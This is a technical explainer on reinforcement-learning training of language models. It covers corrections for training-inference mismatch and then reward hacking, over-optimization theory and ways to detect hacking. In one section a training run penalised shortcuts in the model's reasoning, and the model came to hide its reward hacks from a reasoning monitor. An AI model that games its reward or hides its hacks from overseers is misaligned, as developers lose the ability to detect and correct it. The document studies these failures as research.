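| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated at a fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
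| IcePop: drop tokens outside a fixed ratio interval | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop: drop tokens above a KL limit | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS scored highest on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was less than one point each time, about as much as scores varied between runs. Training without a correction still improved every model, so mismatch does not always cause a collapse. A poorly placed cap did more damage than no cap. Lowering the fixed cap to 1.13 reduced the first model's average to 8.9.

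In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, truncation combined with a rule that rejected whole answers with a large total mismatch worked well and closely followed the VeXact run. The rule worked better when it used only the mismatch between the programs than when it also included the change from training.

### Reducing the mismatch at its source

Correcting the gradient does not close the deployment gap, so Qi, Liu and colleagues propose replacing BF16 with FP16. This older 16-bit format uses three more bits for precision and three fewer for range, which makes its values near 1 eight times as close together. The smaller range can turn tiny gradients into zeros, but training programs can avoid this by scaling the gradients up and then back down.

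They report that FP16 made training more stable and effective across several algorithms, models and two training frameworks. It made the program that generates text agree more closely with the one that trains the model. The benefit did not come from better answers at the start, since before training a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME with BF16, 30.9 with FP16 and 28.4 with 32-bit numbers.

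FP16 helped much less in Yu and colleagues' experiments. It scored about the same as no correction on the first model and only slightly higher on the other two. All three were mixture-of-experts models, in which a smaller rounding error can still change which expert is chosen when two have nearly equal router scores.

Routing replay addresses this problem by recording which experts the generation program used and making the training program use them too. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) calls routing differences the primary source of instability in these models and reports that replay greatly reduced the mismatch and stabilized training. Qi and colleagues found that DPPO without replay outperformed the other methods with replay, and that adding replay improved DPPO further.

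### Does a small learning rate make the limit unnecessary?

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that a pretrained model rarely needs clipping, because destructive updates are unlikely. Qi and colleagues replied that a trust region is essential even at very small learning rates. The VeXact experiments suggest that both can be right, because REINFORCE without any limit was stable when the two programs matched and collapsed when they did not. A small learning rate shortens each step but does not remove the mismatch between the programs, so the limit in Qi and colleagues' test also protects against errors unrelated to step length.

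The learning rate can still affect how the mismatch develops. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as a problem that grows during training, along with gradient noise. Its method lowers the learning rate when the average answer suddenly gets longer, which the paper identifies as an early sign of instability. This stabilized training, kept the mismatch down and gave better peak performance than either a constant rate or importance weights. The result weakens the claim that every stable run needs an explicit trust region, but a rate of 10⁻⁶ may not always be small enough, since the constant rates needed correcting.

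### Why CISPO can be stable

The strongest evidence that training does not always need a trust region comes from Khatri and colleagues. They used CISPO, which does not limit how far the policy moves, with data that could be up to eight updates old. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps, and a larger mixture-of-experts model for 50,000 GPU-hours. Both runs remained stable, and their performance closely followed curves fitted to the earlier part of training.

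Their system also reduced the mismatch by calculating the final layer's scores with 32-bit numbers in both programs. In a separate comparison, this change raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The system computed the capped weight by dividing by the recorded generation probabilities, so the weight accounted for both the mismatch and the age of the data. Yao and colleagues still measured a gap with 32-bit scores alone, and Qi, Liu and colleagues cite runs that collapsed despite the change.

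Differences in the tests may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 problems and 768 answers per batch, and built their recipe from choices that were stable in shorter runs. Qi and colleagues designed their test to expose instability, training repeatedly on 1,460 problems until the model could answer nearly all of them. In their larger experiments, CISPO collapsed on a mixture-of-experts model without routing replay, where the mismatch is likely to be large. No published comparison varies the precision, the number of problems and the limit on the update within one system, so the contribution of each is unknown.

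### Corrections in use

Developers of large models use different remedies. Yu and colleagues attribute KPop's masking rule to the 2026 technical report on the Ling and Ring 2.6 models. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* credits the 2026 report on DeepSeek-V4 with faster versions of calculations whose results do not depend on batch size. GLM-5's training method clips ratios measured against the probabilities recorded during generation, and the MiniMax-M2 models use CISPO.

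Open-source training libraries offer several of these options. Yao and colleagues listed five that had added truncated importance weights by August 2025, including OpenRLHF and verl. verl also implements decoupled PPO, which uses one policy to generate data, a second to limit the update and a third that is trained. Its *Rollout Correction* guide describes importance weights and rejecting unreliable samples as remedies for both numerical mismatch and old data, but the experiments above suggest that the two problems need different settings.

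## Does a guaranteed rise in reward mean a better model?

A guarantee of monotonic improvement applies only to the reward that the algorithm optimizes. For a language model, that reward is usually a proxy, such as a reward model's score or the result of an automatic test, for what the developers want. Where the proxy differs from what they want, the algorithm can keep raising the reward while making the model worse.

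### A perfect guarantee with a flawed reward

Suppose a language model answers each question either accurately or with a confident bluff. An accurate answer is worth 1 and a bluff is worth 0, but the reward model gives an accurate answer 1 and a bluff 1.5. The language model initially bluffs 10 per cent of the time, and each round of training raises that share as far as PPO's clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 allows.

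| Rounds | Share of bluffs | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.04 |

If each answer counts as one action, the surrogate is exact and the improvement theorem's penalty is zero. Every round is then certain to raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. If the clip width were halved to 0.1, the policy would take about 20 rounds instead of 10 to reach 61 per cent bluffs, but its true reward at that point would still be 0.39.

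Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking. Over-optimization is the stage at which further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimization without paying people to judge every policy. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the small models, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the small model scores highest. Finally, they scored the results with the large model.

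As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the true score first rose and then fell. For PPO, the curve fitted

true score = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are constants for each reward model. This score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the formula still holds that far out, the whole gain is lost at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores. The size of the policy mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

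Adding a third behaviour to the example, an unhelpful answer worth 0 on both scales, reproduces this shape. Suppose the reference policy gives the unhelpful answer 60 per cent of the time, an accurate answer 39 per cent and a bluff 1 per cent. The table shows the best policy for three values of β, the coefficient of the reference penalty.

| β | KL from the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
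|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 1/6 | 1.53 | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| 1/10 | 3.33 | 1.40 | 0.21 |

Light optimization mostly replaces unhelpful answers with accurate ones. Stronger optimization replaces accurate answers with bluffs.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a reference penalty. Adding one raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but left its true score at that divergence unchanged. Much like early stopping, the penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of true score against KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

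They also observe that PPO slows the drift from the reference policy by keeping the policy close to a recent version of itself. This seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

### What later studies confirm and revise

Over-optimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data ends. It also cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimization, but with smaller gains each time.

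Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy, the largest achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, by using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and varying M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak true reward, though ln M explained almost as much, 99.0 per cent. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent.

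This theory explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy built in the proof has the same average as the true reward under every policy that can be learned from the data, so optimizing it never lowers the true reward. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained policies using GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One language model scored each answer against a list of criteria, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the total reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

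On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. After training with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, even though its reward had risen.

### Rewards with extreme errors

A limit on KL divergence keeps the policy close to behaviour on which the proxy is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this does not ensure that a higher proxy reward means a better model if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

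Their proof constructs a policy that exploits such errors. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of answers with a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers earns more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / P(reward > t) ]

As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence approaches zero.

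Suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The average reward is then 1.5. With c = 1, the construction gives these results:

| Threshold | Answers above it, after the change | KL divergence | Gain in average reward | Largest gain if rewards were normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 1.48 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
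| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.50 | 0.006 |

The last column assumes the same standard deviation. In the second row, the average reward doubles even though the policy changes only one answer in 10,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true average reward can change by at most 0.0001. TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01 would allow this update.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large. The problem can't occur if the reward is bounded or its errors are light-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

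In tests, two open reward models appeared to have light-tailed rewards. A search for extreme inputs to one of them found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 and added 13 nats of KL divergence.

Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the independence assumption fails, because the answers a reward model overrates most are often bad, like the bluffs in the example. Gao and colleagues had reached a compatible conclusion, since independent, normally distributed noise would have made the true score rise whenever the proxy did.

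### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for the true reward itself. It requires a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let G_true and G_proxy be a new policy's gains over the reference policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

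G_true ≥ (1/r) · [ G_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the reference policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of visits to that pair divided by the reference policy's share. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. This definition requires the reference policy to visit every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

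The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visits can shift the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

With only accurate answers and bluffs, the correlation is −1, so the bound does not apply. With all three behaviours, the correlation is 0.95 because the reference policy rarely bluffs.

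| β | KL | χ² | True reward | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1/6 | 1.53 | 11.6 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 1/10 | 3.33 | 62 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The reference policy's true reward is 0.39, so the bound guarantees that the first two policies improve on the reference, but not that the third does. The bound doesn't guarantee monotonic improvement, since the second policy is worse than the first. The example also shows that a high correlation means little by itself. Between the first and last rows, the KL divergence grows less than fivefold and χ² about 35-fold, because χ² responds much more strongly when a rare behaviour becomes common.

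The bound has the same form as TRPO's, a measured gain minus a penalty for distance, but it requires different things to be close.

| | TRPO's theorem | *Correlated Proxies* |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | The reward used in training | The true reward |
| New policy must stay close to | The old policy, which changes every round | The reference policy, which stays fixed |
| Closeness applies to | Action probabilities in each state | States and actions visited |
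| Also requires | Correct advantages | A proxy correlated with the true reward |
| Penalty for a small change | Proportional to the distance squared | Proportional to the distance |

The last row matters most for conservative updates. As steps get smaller, TRPO's penalty shrinks faster than the gain, but in the bound on true reward, the penalty and the gain shrink at the same rate. Scaling down a change in the policy's visits therefore can't provide a guarantee that the full change lacks.

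Whether the bound certifies an improvement depends on the direction of the policy change. G_proxy is at most √χ², and the bound is positive only if G_proxy exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². The policy must therefore achieve more than about 30 per cent of the largest proxy gain possible at that distance when r = 0.95, and more than about 87 per cent when r = 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can guarantee such a bound on the true reward. Over a long episode, small changes in these probabilities can lead to states that the reference policy rarely visits, where the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong. If a model gives one answer per prompt and the whole answer counts as one action, the two kinds of limit coincide.

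Their experiments compared the two kinds of limit. The scores below are median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. For the chatbot, a larger reward model provided the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
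| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every task required some limit. On insulin dosing, only training with the limit on visits improved on the reference policy. The chatbot results do not clearly favour χ², because its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

Developers would struggle to fully reproduce the bound or these results, because calculating r and choosing the best penalty strength both require some measurements of the true reward. Even with those measurements, the bound may be useless. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards, but the bound never guarantees any improvement.

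### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A proxy can also fail because training changes what it measures. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

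*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's full safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

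If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, and the 61 per cent drop greatly overstates the change in behaviour. A guarantee of monotonic improvement would not have helped, because the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its hacks.

### Time to notice and stop

Small updates can't correct a flawed reward, but they spread the harm over more rounds, which gives developers more chances to notice it and stop training. Some evidence suggests that stopping works. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to choose when to end training for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from a run with the same kind of reward model and a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty also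 restricts useful changes.

The time developers have before hacking begins varies widely. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, it began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six runs, the exploited feature became at least 40 per cent more common within the next 100 steps, so checking every few hundred steps could miss the whole transition.

Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late answers found it in all six, and placed its start within six steps of the researchers' estimated range. This shows that training logs contain evidence of the hacking, but since the agent had the later answers to compare, it doesn't show that the agent would detect hacking in time.

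*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing of reward hacking across 325 training runs on programming problems. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers were hacks. In some runs, the model could pass by writing its own weak tests. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem, but hacking still occurred in this study, where the reward could not exceed 3.5.

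The onset of reward hacking varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. It also varied between repeated runs with the same settings. Models that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, so a low initial rate of hacking does not guarantee a late onset.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs and predicts when hacking will begin, before the main run starts. Its median error was 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Using the simulator to choose the order of problems delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97 per cent compared with four standard orders. Accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was also about 5 per cent higher in relative terms.

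These results support training slowly and monitoring closely, but they don't isolate the effect of PPO's clip width or TRPO's KL limit. Slower training helps only if developers can use the extra time to measure something other than the reward. Training can also make such a measurement less reliable. In the Google run, a monitor that checked the model's reasoning for admissions of hacking would have missed a growing share of the hacks.
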